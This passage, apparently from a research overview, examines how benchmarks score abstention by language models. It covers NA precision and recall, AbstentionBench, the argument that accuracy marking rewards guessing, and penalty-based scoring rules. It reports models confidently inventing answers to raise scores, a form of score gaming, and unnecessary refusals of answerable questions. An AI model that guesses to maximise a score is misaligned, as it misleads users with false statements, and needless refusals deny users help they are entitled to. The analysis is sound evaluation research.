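|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 66 | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| Answerable: wrong | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Answerable: NA | 0 | 26 | 80 | 0 |
| Unanswerable: NA | 6 | 18 | 20 | 0 |
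| Unanswerable: invented answer | 14 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| **Accuracy** | 72% | 68% | 20% | 80% |
| **Average of the two class accuracies** | 56% | 76% | 50% | 50% |

A has the higher overall accuracy, but B is well ahead if we calculate accuracy separately for the answerable and unanswerable questions and average the two. A gets 82.5% of the answerable questions and 30% of the unanswerable ones right, for an average of 56.25%. B gets 62.5% and 90%, for an average of 76.25%.

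The two measures disagree because overall accuracy depends on the mix of questions. If n is the share of unanswerable questions, a the accuracy on answerable questions and u the accuracy on unanswerable ones, then

accuracy = (1 − n) × a + n × u.

A and B tie when n is 25%. With the proportions of the SQuAD 2.0 test set, A would score 57% and B 76%. With those of the Austen timeline, A would score 74% and B 67%. Adding or removing a few unanswerable questions can therefore change which model comes first, even if neither model's reading ability changes.

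Averaging the two class accuracies removes this dependence and gives both trivial strategies 50%, but a few questions can then carry a lot of weight. In the invented test, each unanswerable question counts four times as much as an answerable one. In LongMemEval, it would count almost 16 times as much, and LLM judges disagree most often on its 30 unanswerable questions. The harmonic mean that Glockner and colleagues use for NeoQA has the same weakness, but it penalises one-sided behaviour more. With it, A scores 44%, B scores 74% and both trivial strategies score zero.

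Accuracy and the class average both count an unnecessary NA answer as a wrong answer, so neither shows what kind of mistakes a model makes. Model A gives 28 wrong answers, while model B gives six, plus 26 unnecessary NA answers. Scoring rules with an error penalty score a wrong answer lower than an unnecessary NA.

### Precision, recall and over-abstention

Three other figures describe the NA answers themselves:

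- NA precision = NA answers to unanswerable questions / all NA answers
- NA recall = NA answers to unanswerable questions / all unanswerable questions
- Over-abstention rate = NA answers to answerable questions / all answerable questions

| | Model A | Model B | Always NA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NA precision | 6/6 = 100% | 18/44 = 41% | 20/100 = 20% |
| NA recall | 6/20 = 30% | 18/20 = 90% | 20/20 = 100% |
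| Over-abstention rate | 0/80 = 0% | 26/80 = 32.5% | 80/80 = 100% |

A's perfect precision means that a user can trust its NA answers. But precision doesn't count the 14 unanswerable questions for which A invented answers, and a model that gave only one NA answer in the whole test would have the same precision if that answer was correct. Recall doesn't count wrong NA answers, so a model that always replies "Unknown" scores 100%. A model that never gives the NA answer has a perfect over-abstention rate. None of the three measures depends on whether the substantive answers are right, so A would keep the same figures if it got all 80 answerable questions wrong.

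Researchers often combine precision and recall in an F1 score, using the same formula as word-overlap F1 but applying it to whole replies. A scores 46%, B 56% and always-NA 33%. *Knowing When Not to Answer: Evaluating Abstention in Multimodal Reasoning Systems* (2026), which tested GPT-5 and other models on material with images as well as text, reports the Matthews correlation coefficient instead. Applied to NA answers alone, this is the correlation between whether a question is unanswerable and whether the model answers NA. A scores slightly higher than B on this measure, 0.51 against 0.46, because B's 26 unnecessary NA answers weaken the correlation. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on which measure is published.

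"Recall" has two meanings in this literature. Wilcox and colleagues divide correct abstentions by correct abstentions plus all wrong answers, including wrong answers to questions that had a correct option. By that definition, A's recall falls from 30% to 18% (6 of 34) and B's from 90% to 75% (18 of 24). The broader definition makes sense for abstention out of doubt, because a model that was about to answer wrongly should have abstained. It makes less sense for NA answers in a reading test, because if the text names the cook and the model names the passenger, "The text does not say" would have been wrong too.

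### Accuracy against coverage

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers substantively. Model A covers 94% of the test and gets 70% of those answers right. Model B covers 56% and gets 89% right. Model B may be better at telling which of its answers are correct, or it may only be more cautious. We can't tell which from these figures.

A fair comparison requires a confidence value for each answer. Ranking A's answers from most to least confident and calculating accuracy for the top ten, the top 20 and so on gives a curve of accuracy against coverage. If 50 of A's 56 most confident answers are right, A matches B at the same coverage, and the two differ only in how many questions they choose to answer. If only 42 are right (75%), B is better at choosing what to answer. If A's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the curve stays flat at about 70%.

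Unanswerable questions limit the curve's height. In this test, a perfect reader would answer every question correctly up to 80% coverage. If it had to answer the remaining 20 questions, its accuracy would fall to 80%, because no substantive answer to them is right.

The first SQuAD 2.0 systems could have produced such curves by varying the threshold at which they left an answer blank, but Rajpurkar and colleagues reported only one point for each system. The tuned thresholds worked slightly better than returning the output to which the system gave the highest probability, possibly because the training and test sets had different proportions of unanswerable questions. A threshold that works best for one proportion may work badly for another.

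The Arctic results show how much coverage can matter. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of the questions that had a correct option, but the published rates imply that it was right about 92% of the time when it did answer one. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra answered all of these questions and got about 52% right, so it still found more of the correct options than Astra, which found about 34%. Abstaining evidently spared Astra many wrong answers and lost it some right ones, but without confidence values we can't tell what it would have scored at Terra's coverage.

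A model lowers its coverage by the same amount whether it reports that the text doesn't contain the answer or declines to answer. A coverage curve therefore doesn't distinguish a model that correctly finds no answer in the text from one that failed to follow the text.

### AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench is the broadest collection of unanswerable questions, with more than 35,000 of them alongside answerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues selected 17 existing datasets from a shortlist of 82 and made three more by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science exam questions. One of the altered questions consists only of "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?" and four pairs of places in a cell as answer options. The reasoning model s1.1 chose "ribosome to the proteasome" and wrote a short justification.

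For each of the six categories, the table shows an example and the recall of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model for which Kirichenko and colleagues published exact figures by category.

| Category | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics | 79% |
| False premise | When George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* | 53% |
| Stale | The current audience score of a television series | 95% |
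| Subjective | Who is the most innovative living inventor | 73% |
| Underspecified context | What a university holds every February, when the passage doesn't mention February | 69% |
| Underspecified intent | When "we" last missed a basketball tournament | 82% |

Kirichenko and colleagues found that the leading models struggled with every category except questions with unknown answers. Recall ranged across datasets from near-perfect on a set of "known unknowns" to almost zero on medical questions from which the researchers had removed patient details. For reading tests, the relevant category is underspecified context, which includes SQuAD 2.0, BBQ and a set of questions on computer science papers. A model's average over all 20 datasets also depends on how it handles moral dilemmas and out-of-date news.

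Besides "I don't know", the LLM judge counts requests for clarification, corrections of false premises and answers with strong caveats as abstentions. This broad definition suits such a varied collection, but recall doesn't show whether a model gave the right reason, because a flat refusal scores the same as an accurate account of what the passage leaves out.

The judge's prompt also contains the benchmark's label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that the label may be wrong. A judge that relies on the label would make models look better than they are. In the hand-marked sample, the judge missed 17% of the real abstentions, and 14% of the replies it counted as abstentions were not abstentions.

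Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because precision was close to 100% for most models on most datasets. This is a reasonable response to the objection that a model can get perfect recall by always abstaining, but high precision is easier to achieve when unanswerable questions are common. A model that abstains on 70% of unanswerable questions and 2% of answerable ones has a precision of 97% on a test with 500 of each. If only 50 of the 1,000 questions are unanswerable, its precision falls to 65%. A user who mostly asks questions that the text answers would therefore find a larger share of the model's abstentions mistaken than the benchmark suggests.

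### Does training models to reason make them abstain less?

AbstentionBench's best-known finding is that models trained to reason at length before answering became worse at abstaining. The table gives averages over the datasets, with accuracy measured on answerable questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, trained from Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 43% |
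| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, trained from Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |

Recall fell by 28 points in one pair and 20 in the other, which gives the 24% average drop that Kirichenko and colleagues report. Accuracy rose slightly in both. Model size made little difference, with the 405-billion-parameter Llama only two points ahead of the 8-billion-parameter one.

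In a typical failure, s1.1 was given a question about how fast the top of a ladder was sliding, with neither the ladder's length nor the speed of its foot. It identified the missing length in its reasoning, but then tried several lengths to find one that fitted the listed options and chose 6√2 metres per second. When the judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, recall rose but precision fell, because the reasoning also contained doubts about answerable questions.

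Part of the drop may come from the set-up. The researchers stopped the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and added a "Final Answer" heading, which encourages a definite reply. But a tight limit alone is unlikely to explain the result, because when they raised s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy improved while recall stayed flat or fell. OpenAI's o1 fits the pattern less well, as it was only three points behind GPT-4o and raising its reasoning effort had no consistent effect. The evidence that reasoning training causes the decline comes mainly from two pairs of open models.

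Later work supports the description of the failure better than it supports the claim about its cause. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) tested Qwen3 reasoning models on 744 questions, partly from AbstentionBench. The 4-billion-parameter model got 90.6% of the answerable questions right and never abstained on them, but it abstained on only 47.0% of the unanswerable ones. Its overall score was 66.9%. These three figures imply that about 54% of the questions were unanswerable, so always abstaining would have scored about 54%.

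A two-sentence instruction to answer answerable questions and abstain from the rest raised the model's recall to 74.8%, with almost no loss elsewhere. Li and Gu then trained the model to behave as if it had that instruction, using a single payphone problem that omitted the call's initial rate. Recall rose to 86.1%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell to 87.1% and over-abstention rose to 3.2%. Such a large gain from one example suggests that the model could already detect missing information and mostly had to be trained to report it.

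### Newer models on AbstentionBench

*TIAR* (2026), a study of a method for training models to abstain, used AbstentionBench with the same small judge. The leaderboard site Wizwand lists results for three commercial models from late 2025 beside TIAR's, evidently from the same evaluation. The figures below come from Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* and its companion pages for FreshQA, QAQA, BBQ and BB Known Unk. Each cell gives recall, then precision, in percent.

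| Dataset | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known unknowns | 95.7 / 91.7 | 100 / 88.5 | 82.6 / 86.4 |
| BBQ (underspecified context) | 84.3 / 87.8 | 100 / 78.5 | 96.1 / 98.0 |
| QAQA (false premises) | 59.3 / 74.4 | 55.6 / 83.3 | 66.7 / 87.8 |
| UMWP (unsolvable maths problems) | 67.9 / 100 | 62.3 / 100 | 62.3 / 100 |
| FreshQA (stale answers) | 35.7 / 76.9 | 73.2 / 77.4 | 19.6 / 100 |

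The samples seem to be small. The three recall figures for maths all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 53, so the gap between GPT-5.2 and the other two models is three questions. AbstentionBench has a fast version with 100 questions per dataset, which would be consistent with a sample this small.

On the maths problems, all three models resemble model A. Their NA answers were always right, but they answered roughly a third of the problems that had no solution. On BBQ, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is closer to model B. Its percentages fit a sample of 51 unanswerable and 49 answerable questions, in which it abstained on all the unanswerable ones and 14 of the answerable ones. Its recall of 100% is the best in that row, but Gemini 3 missed only two unanswerable questions and abstained unnecessarily only once.

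The low recall on FreshQA may be due to outdated labels rather than models failing to abstain when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled a question unanswerable if its answer had changed between October and December 2024, after the models they tested had finished training. If the newer evaluation kept those dates, a model trained on data from 2025 could know the updated answer, and the benchmark would count its correct reply as a failure to abstain.

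## The argument that accuracy marking rewards guessing

Plain accuracy scoring gives zero to both a wrong answer and an unnecessary "I don't know", so a model in doubt loses nothing by guessing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this helps explain why language models still hallucinate, that is, confidently state plausible falsehoods. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech. The article came out in *Nature* in April 2026, seven months after their preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

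The argument runs as follows:

1. An abstention earns nothing.
2. A guess has some chance of being right.
3. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and on average it scores better.
4. Developers select and train models on such scores.
5. Models therefore learn to guess.

Kalai and colleagues prove the argument's claim about scores, which is that some guess always earns a higher average mark than abstaining, however unsure the model is. The proof covers any question with a finite number of plausible replies. The model can give each reply a probability of being right. At least one reply is right, so the probabilities add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be above zero. A reply's average mark equals its probability of being right, so that reply earns more on average than an abstention, which is assumed to earn zero.

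OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the preprint, gives the example of a model asked for somebody's birthday when it has no information about the date. The answer "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 such questions, guessing would earn about three marks and produce about 997 false statements. Always replying "I don't know" would earn no marks but produce no false statements, and a ranking by accuracy would put it below guessing.

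No proof can settle the claims about developers and training, because they are about how companies work. They also concern why guessing persists, not how it starts. Models already make things up after pretraining, when they learn to predict the next word of a huge body of text. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate at this stage should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training is supposed to remove such errors. Saying that "models learn to guess" is therefore slightly too strong, because they already guess after pretraining and accuracy marking gives developers little reason to train them out of it.

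### Ten popular benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues checked how common this kind of marking is by looking at four well-known leaderboards in June 2025. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, are benchmarks with their own rankings. Together the four covered ten different benchmarks, and only one gave any credit for "I don't know".

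| How a reply earns its mark | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the right option or matches the right string | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BBH | None |
| Means the same as the gold answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Either of the above, depending on the question | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Follows instructions that a program can check | IFEval | None |
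| Supplies a software patch that passes the tests | SWE-bench | None |
| Gets a score from 1 to 10 from an LLM judge | WildBench | Some |

Even WildBench, which uses real conversations with users, may favour guessing. Its marking guide gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score less than a partly invented answer. Elsewhere, LLM judges add to the incentive to guess because they sometimes accept a long wrong answer as correct.

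The researchers chose the ten benchmarks for their prominence. That suits an argument about what developers pay attention to, but such a small, selective sample is weak evidence about benchmarks in general. Kalai and colleagues point out that the full HELM collection has hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know". One is BBQ, a test of social bias, which HELM lists on a separate safety leaderboard.

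Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues don't accept this as a measure of hallucination, with good reason. A model that answered every question wrongly, but gave its confidence as 0% each time, would get a perfect calibration score.

### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

Accuracy can favour a model that guesses, as results from two OpenAI models show. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions with no accompanying text. They ran the test once with the questions alone and once with an added instruction to guess if unsure, because only correct answers would earn credit. The table gives the results in percent.

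| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

With the questions alone, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. It got about 200 more questions right but gave about 2,400 more wrong answers, or 12 for every extra right one. OpenAI published somewhat different figures from an earlier run, but the pattern is the same. In that run, GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong.

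The instruction to guess put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini, so o4-mini's earlier lead didn't come from knowing more. When GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the new answers were right. Most users would probably rather not have these new answers, but under plain accuracy they can only raise the score.

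The comparison can't show that accuracy marking caused o4-mini's guessing, since the two models differ in many other ways. In one respect it even counts against the argument, because OpenAI released the newer model, GPT-5-mini, although it was less accurate on SimpleQA. A developer that chose models only by their accuracy on that test would not have done so.

### The likeliest label

Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so "I don't know" never earns a mark. In a reading benchmark with unanswerable questions, the gold answer is sometimes NA, which makes "unknown" another candidate answer with its own probability of being right. The proof assumes that every abstention scores zero, so it does not apply to such a benchmark as it stands.

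Plain accuracy then favours whichever reply is most likely to match the gold answer:

best reply = the reply r with the highest P(r is the gold answer).

Suppose a model has read the early chapters of Ada's story and is asked which city her brother is in. The text seems to point to Paris or Lyon, but it may not settle the question. The table shows the best reply for four sets of probabilities.

| "Paris" | "Lyon" | Text is silent | Best reply | Chance that it is right |
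|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 | "Paris" | 45% |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | NA | 40% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Either city | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | NA | 97% |

In the top row, the best reply is "Paris", even though it is probably wrong, because accuracy scoring favors whichever answer the model gives the highest probability, however low that probability is. In the third row, two candidates are tied, as the cook and the passenger were for the reader, and the model can do no better than pick one at random. An NA option therefore rewards a model for recognizing that the text doesn't give the answer, but it doesn't stop the model from guessing between candidates.

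In the second row, NA is the best reply even though the model assigns a 60% probability to the text naming the city. That 60% is split between Paris and Lyon, and neither city's share exceeds the 40% for NA. The effect grows with more candidates. If ten cities had a probability of 8% each, the remaining 20% would be enough to make NA the best reply. Plain accuracy can thus reward a model for replying NA, as well as for naming a city, when it assigns that reply a probability below 50%.

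The best reply also depends on how common unanswerable questions are. Suppose the text either gives the answer Paris or gives no answer, and the evidence the model finds in it is three times as likely if it gives no answer. On the SQuAD 2.0 test set, where 48.9% of the questions have no answer, the probability that the text gives no answer is about 74%, so the model should answer NA. On LongMemEval, where 6% of the questions call for abstention, the same evidence gives a probability of about 16%, so the model should answer "Paris". A model that has learned the mix of questions in a benchmark can therefore raise its accuracy without understanding the text any better.

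In OAKS-Novel, this mix changes over the course of a book, because NA can be correct only at the start. Once a model is sure that the text has revealed the answer, it should never choose NA again, even if it has lost track of the plot. In the sample timeline for *Pride and Prejudice*, NA is correct in three of the 19 chunks and "He is proud and disagreeable" in seven. A model that hadn't followed the text at all would therefore score best by choosing "He is proud and disagreeable" every time.

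Accuracy gives no reward for guessing on the unanswerable part of FaithEval, where the gold answer is always "unknown". But models can still guess when a test doesn't reward it. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe, and the prompt explicitly allowed the reply "NA" for unknown species. NA was always right, yet 33.6% of the 11,399 replies assigned the species to a group. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. Some models may have mistaken the made-up Latin names for real species, and so failed to recognise that anything was missing. Others may have guessed out of habit, as the argument about training would predict.

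### How much scores shape training

Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores throughout a model's development, including in their choice of data and algorithms. Their evidence is mostly about what companies publish. Google's description of Gemini 2.5 Pro reports results on several of the accuracy benchmarks in the survey, and OpenAI has published scores on many of the same ones. The AI Index for 2025, by contrast, said that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction".

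This is good evidence that companies want high accuracy, but much weaker evidence that accuracy marking is what keeps models guessing. OpenAI itself concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and describes them as setting the wrong incentives. A direct test would train two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one would earn credit for abstaining. The *Nature* article has no such experiment, but it does show how the pressure might work. When four leading models checked their own answers for consistency and abstained if the answers disagreed, they made fewer mistakes but also lost accuracy under the usual marking, so a team that had to defend its accuracy score would have a reason to leave the check out.

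*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of hallucination, a model's inability to recall a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them empirically. To separate them, the study compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to recall an answer in both cases, but the honest reply differs. The paper presents this work as a complement to the argument, not a correction.

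Another explanation blames human raters. Developers often train models with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two replies a person would prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), reward models inherit their raters' frequent preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. The model being trained then learns to sound sure, regardless of how leaderboards score abstention. If this is a large part of the problem, giving credit for abstention on public benchmarks would help less than Kalai and colleagues hope. The two explanations are compatible, and nobody in this exchange has measured how much each contributes.

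The wide range of results in the microbe test also suggests that developers have a good deal of freedom despite leaderboards. Companies competing on much the same benchmarks have produced models that range from almost never inventing an answer in that test to nearly always doing so. Size and ability must explain some of this, since the worst model was small, but the best was small too. Some developers also look beyond accuracy. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, cited in the *Nature* article, uses a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

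The argument is most convincing where developers train directly on right-or-wrong marks, because the marks then change the model itself as well as influencing which model people choose. AbstentionBench found that models abstained less after reasoning training, which fits this account, but the result doesn't separate the effect of the marking from that of the rest of the training.

### Better knowledge and search

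Better models and better search may make it unimportant whether marking rewards guessing, since a model that knew every answer would never have to guess. In Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*, Erik Velldal, a professor of informatics at the University of Oslo, says that hallucination had become less of a problem over the previous year, mainly because models increasingly work with internet searches and other tools. But the same article reports that when the Norwegian broadcaster NRK had language models answer questions about the news from public broadcasters' websites, 45% of the answers contained significant errors.

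Kalai and colleagues anticipated the point in their preprint. Their proof holds for any model, including one with a search engine, so accuracy still rewards a guess whenever the search is inconclusive. Search also does little to prevent some mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word, and some answers can't be looked up, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. OpenAI grants that some models get close to 100% on simple tests such as SimpleQA, but says that accuracy in real use will always stay below 100%.

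Both sides can be right, because one is describing the incentive to guess and the other the harm that guessing does. If search settles 95% of a user's questions, guessing is still the best policy under accuracy marking for the other 5%, but the user sees far fewer invented answers. Whether the remaining harm is small enough depends on the questions that are left, which may well be the ones where a mistake is hardest for the user to spot.

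The preprint's remark about unanswerable questions is based on the assumption that a model can't earn a mark on them. In a reading benchmark where the gold answer to these questions is NA, a model can earn the mark, and a perfect reader could score 100% without guessing. Better reading would then remove the reason to guess, at least on questions with correct labels. Some of the "unanswerable" labels in SQuAD 2.0 are wrong, so even a perfect reader would sometimes score higher by guessing what the annotator thought.

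A model can avoid wrong guesses without being more capable, because recognising that it doesn't know an answer can be easier than finding the answer. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say that it doesn't know, while a model that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Similarly, a model taking a reading test may be unable to solve the mystery but still able to tell that it hasn't been given chapter nine yet.

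### Whether users want more abstention

The sharpest criticism concerns the remedy. Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, told *Science* that "fixing hallucinations would kill the product", in an article that sciencehabit excerpted on Slashdot under the title *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*. Xing worries that people would take their questions elsewhere if ChatGPT admitted ignorance too often. In an essay that Science Norway quotes, he estimated from the preprint's data that a model following its advice might say "I don't know" to about a third of questions, and predicted that users would "likely abandon such systems rapidly".

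Velldal only partly disagrees. He would rather have a model respond with "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, and he thinks people want clear answers "but not if they're wrong". He also says that a model isn't much use if it keeps declining to help in order to avoid mistakes.

Xing's prediction is plausible, but it is not a finding about users. How often a model abstains also depends heavily on the questions. GPT-5-mini declined to answer more than half of SimpleQA, which is full of obscure facts, but it would presumably decline far fewer everyday questions. A refusal that suggests where to look, such as "I don't know, but the parish register might tell you", is also easier to accept than a bare one.

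Kalai and colleagues treat accuracy marking as a distortion that keeps models from behaving as they should. But if Xing is right about what users want, accuracy marking would partly reflect demand, and companies would have a commercial reason to build confident models even if every benchmark penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues hold that how much harm a mistake does depends on the situation. An invented meaning for an acronym does less damage than an invented capacity limit for a lift. OpenAI's published guidelines rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences. The *Nature* article therefore proposes telling the model in the prompt how mistakes will count, so that it can guess when guessing is wanted. The article acknowledges that real users rarely specify this.

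Velldal also questions how an "I don't know" option would work for essays and research summaries. A model may be sure of only thirty-five of the forty claims in a summary. The preprint counts any reply containing a falsehood as an error, but acknowledges that degrees of error would be more natural for long texts. Reading benchmarks mostly avoid this difficulty because their answers are short.

They also avoid part of Xing's objection. A person who asks a chatbot for a birthday gains nothing from "I don't know", but a tenant who asks whether a lease allows pets and is told that the lease doesn't mention them has learned something about the lease and can ask the landlord.

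## Scoring rules that penalise wrong answers

Guessing pays under plain accuracy because a wrong answer costs no more than an abstention. The obvious remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. Suppose also, for now, that every question has an answer, so "unknown" is never correct. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

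p − (1 − p) × L

points, while abstaining earns nothing. Answering is therefore better only if

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L).

This break-even probability t is the correctness threshold. For each of four penalties, the table lists t and the average score for an answer that is 60% likely to be right.

| Penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Average score at 60% | Better choice at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
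| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

A benchmark can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering earns p on average and abstaining earns t, so answering is again better if p exceeds t. Subtracting t from each mark and dividing by 1 − t converts these marks into the first set, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t), which equals −L, for a wrong answer. A penalty of 3 is therefore equivalent to 75% credit for abstaining.

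*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a third version, which gives 1 − t for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. This version makes it easier to average results over several thresholds. With the first set of marks, one wrong answer at L = 9 loses as many marks as nine wrong answers at L = 1, so the strictest test would dominate the average.

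All three versions reward a model for answering only when its probability of being right is above the threshold. Terven and colleagues point out that this doesn't ensure that the model can estimate that probability accurately.

### Open rubrics

Benchmarks that penalise errors have usually applied the penalty during marking without mentioning it in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which are questions that include the scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. With a penalty of L = 1, the model could be told that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, and that it should therefore abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. With L = 0, it would be told to make its best guess.

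A hidden penalty of 1 favours models that answer when their confidence is above 50%, a threshold that is too low for some uses and too high for others. If the prompt states the penalty, the same model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high. A model that scores well at several penalties shows that it can control when it abstains.

The second part of Kalai and colleagues' proposal is to add a scoring instruction to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because special tests of hallucination seldom appear on the main leaderboards. This requires a way to recognise abstentions, but no new questions or gold answers.

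They also tested whether an open rubric would change which techniques developers adopt, using the consistency check that lowered accuracy under the usual marking. With the rubric in the prompt, the check improved the scores of all four models at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, so a team competing on any of those scores would have a reason to keep it. At a penalty of 0, however, the technique was a different one, because the model picked the better of its two answers when they disagreed instead of abstaining. The result still supports the proposal, because a developer can adapt a technique to the penalty only if the penalty is known.

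### Four older rules and a newer one

Multiple-choice exams have long used negative marking to cancel out blind guessing. With k options, a wrong answer loses 1/(k − 1) points, so a random guess earns zero on average. The American SAT deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer on five-option questions until 2016.

Peñas and Rodrigo (2011) proposed a rule called c@1 in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*. It gives partial credit for unanswered questions and takes nothing off for wrong answers. The credit for each unanswered question equals the share of the whole test that the system got right. QA4MRE, a series of European reading tests, used c@1 to rank systems.

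*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) scores SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, with an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. This single number is meant to reflect both how many questions a model gets right and how reliable its answers are.

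*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tests systems that answer questions with the help of web pages. It penalises wrong answers because they can damage a user's trust more than missing ones. A perfect answer earns 1 point, an acceptable one with minor errors 0.5, a missing one 0 and an incorrect one −1. Automatic marking gives both perfect and acceptable answers 1 point.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) applies the same penalty to 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without a text or a search engine. The test is meant to measure both how many facts a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it lacks them.

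In the table, a test has n questions, of which a model gets R right, gets W wrong and leaves U unanswered. The last column gives the probability of being right above which answering one more question raises the expected score. For c@1 and the F-score, this threshold comes from comparing the score before and after that answer.

| Rule | Score | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Exam with k options | R − W/(k − 1) | 1/k |
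| c@1 | (R + U × R/n) / n | About R/(n + U) |
| F-score | 2R / (n + R + W) | R/(n + R + W) |
| CRAG, automatic version | (R − W) / n | 50% |
| AA-Omniscience | 100 × (R − W) / n | 50% |

Negative marking in exams does little to deter informed guessing. A student who can rule out one of five options has a 25% chance of guessing correctly from the rest, which is above the 20% at which guessing breaks even. Some students also leave questions blank even when a guess would probably help them, so the marks partly measure their attitude to risk.

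Under c@1 and the F-score, the threshold for a worthwhile guess depends on the model's own results, and a weak model has more reason to guess than a strong one. A model with 10 right answers and 50 blanks out of 100 gains under c@1 from any guess with more than about a 7% chance of being right. Under the F-score, the threshold is half the score, so it never exceeds 50%. Wei and colleagues note that a model scoring below 50% should always guess if it is at least 50% sure. The loophole is wider than this, since GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4%, would have gained from any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right.

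The rules can also rank models differently. The next table uses the SimpleQA results that Wei and colleagues published for four models from 2024. The c@1 and penalised scores are calculated from those results. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | c@1 | F-score | Score with L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 46.6 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.6 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
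| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 8.9 | 8.2 | −14.5 |

GPT-4o scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the F-score, slightly lower on c@1 and far lower with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. With that penalty, GPT-4o also scores lower than Claude 3 Haiku, which got only about one question in 20 right, and all four models score lower than a system that never answered, which would get zero.

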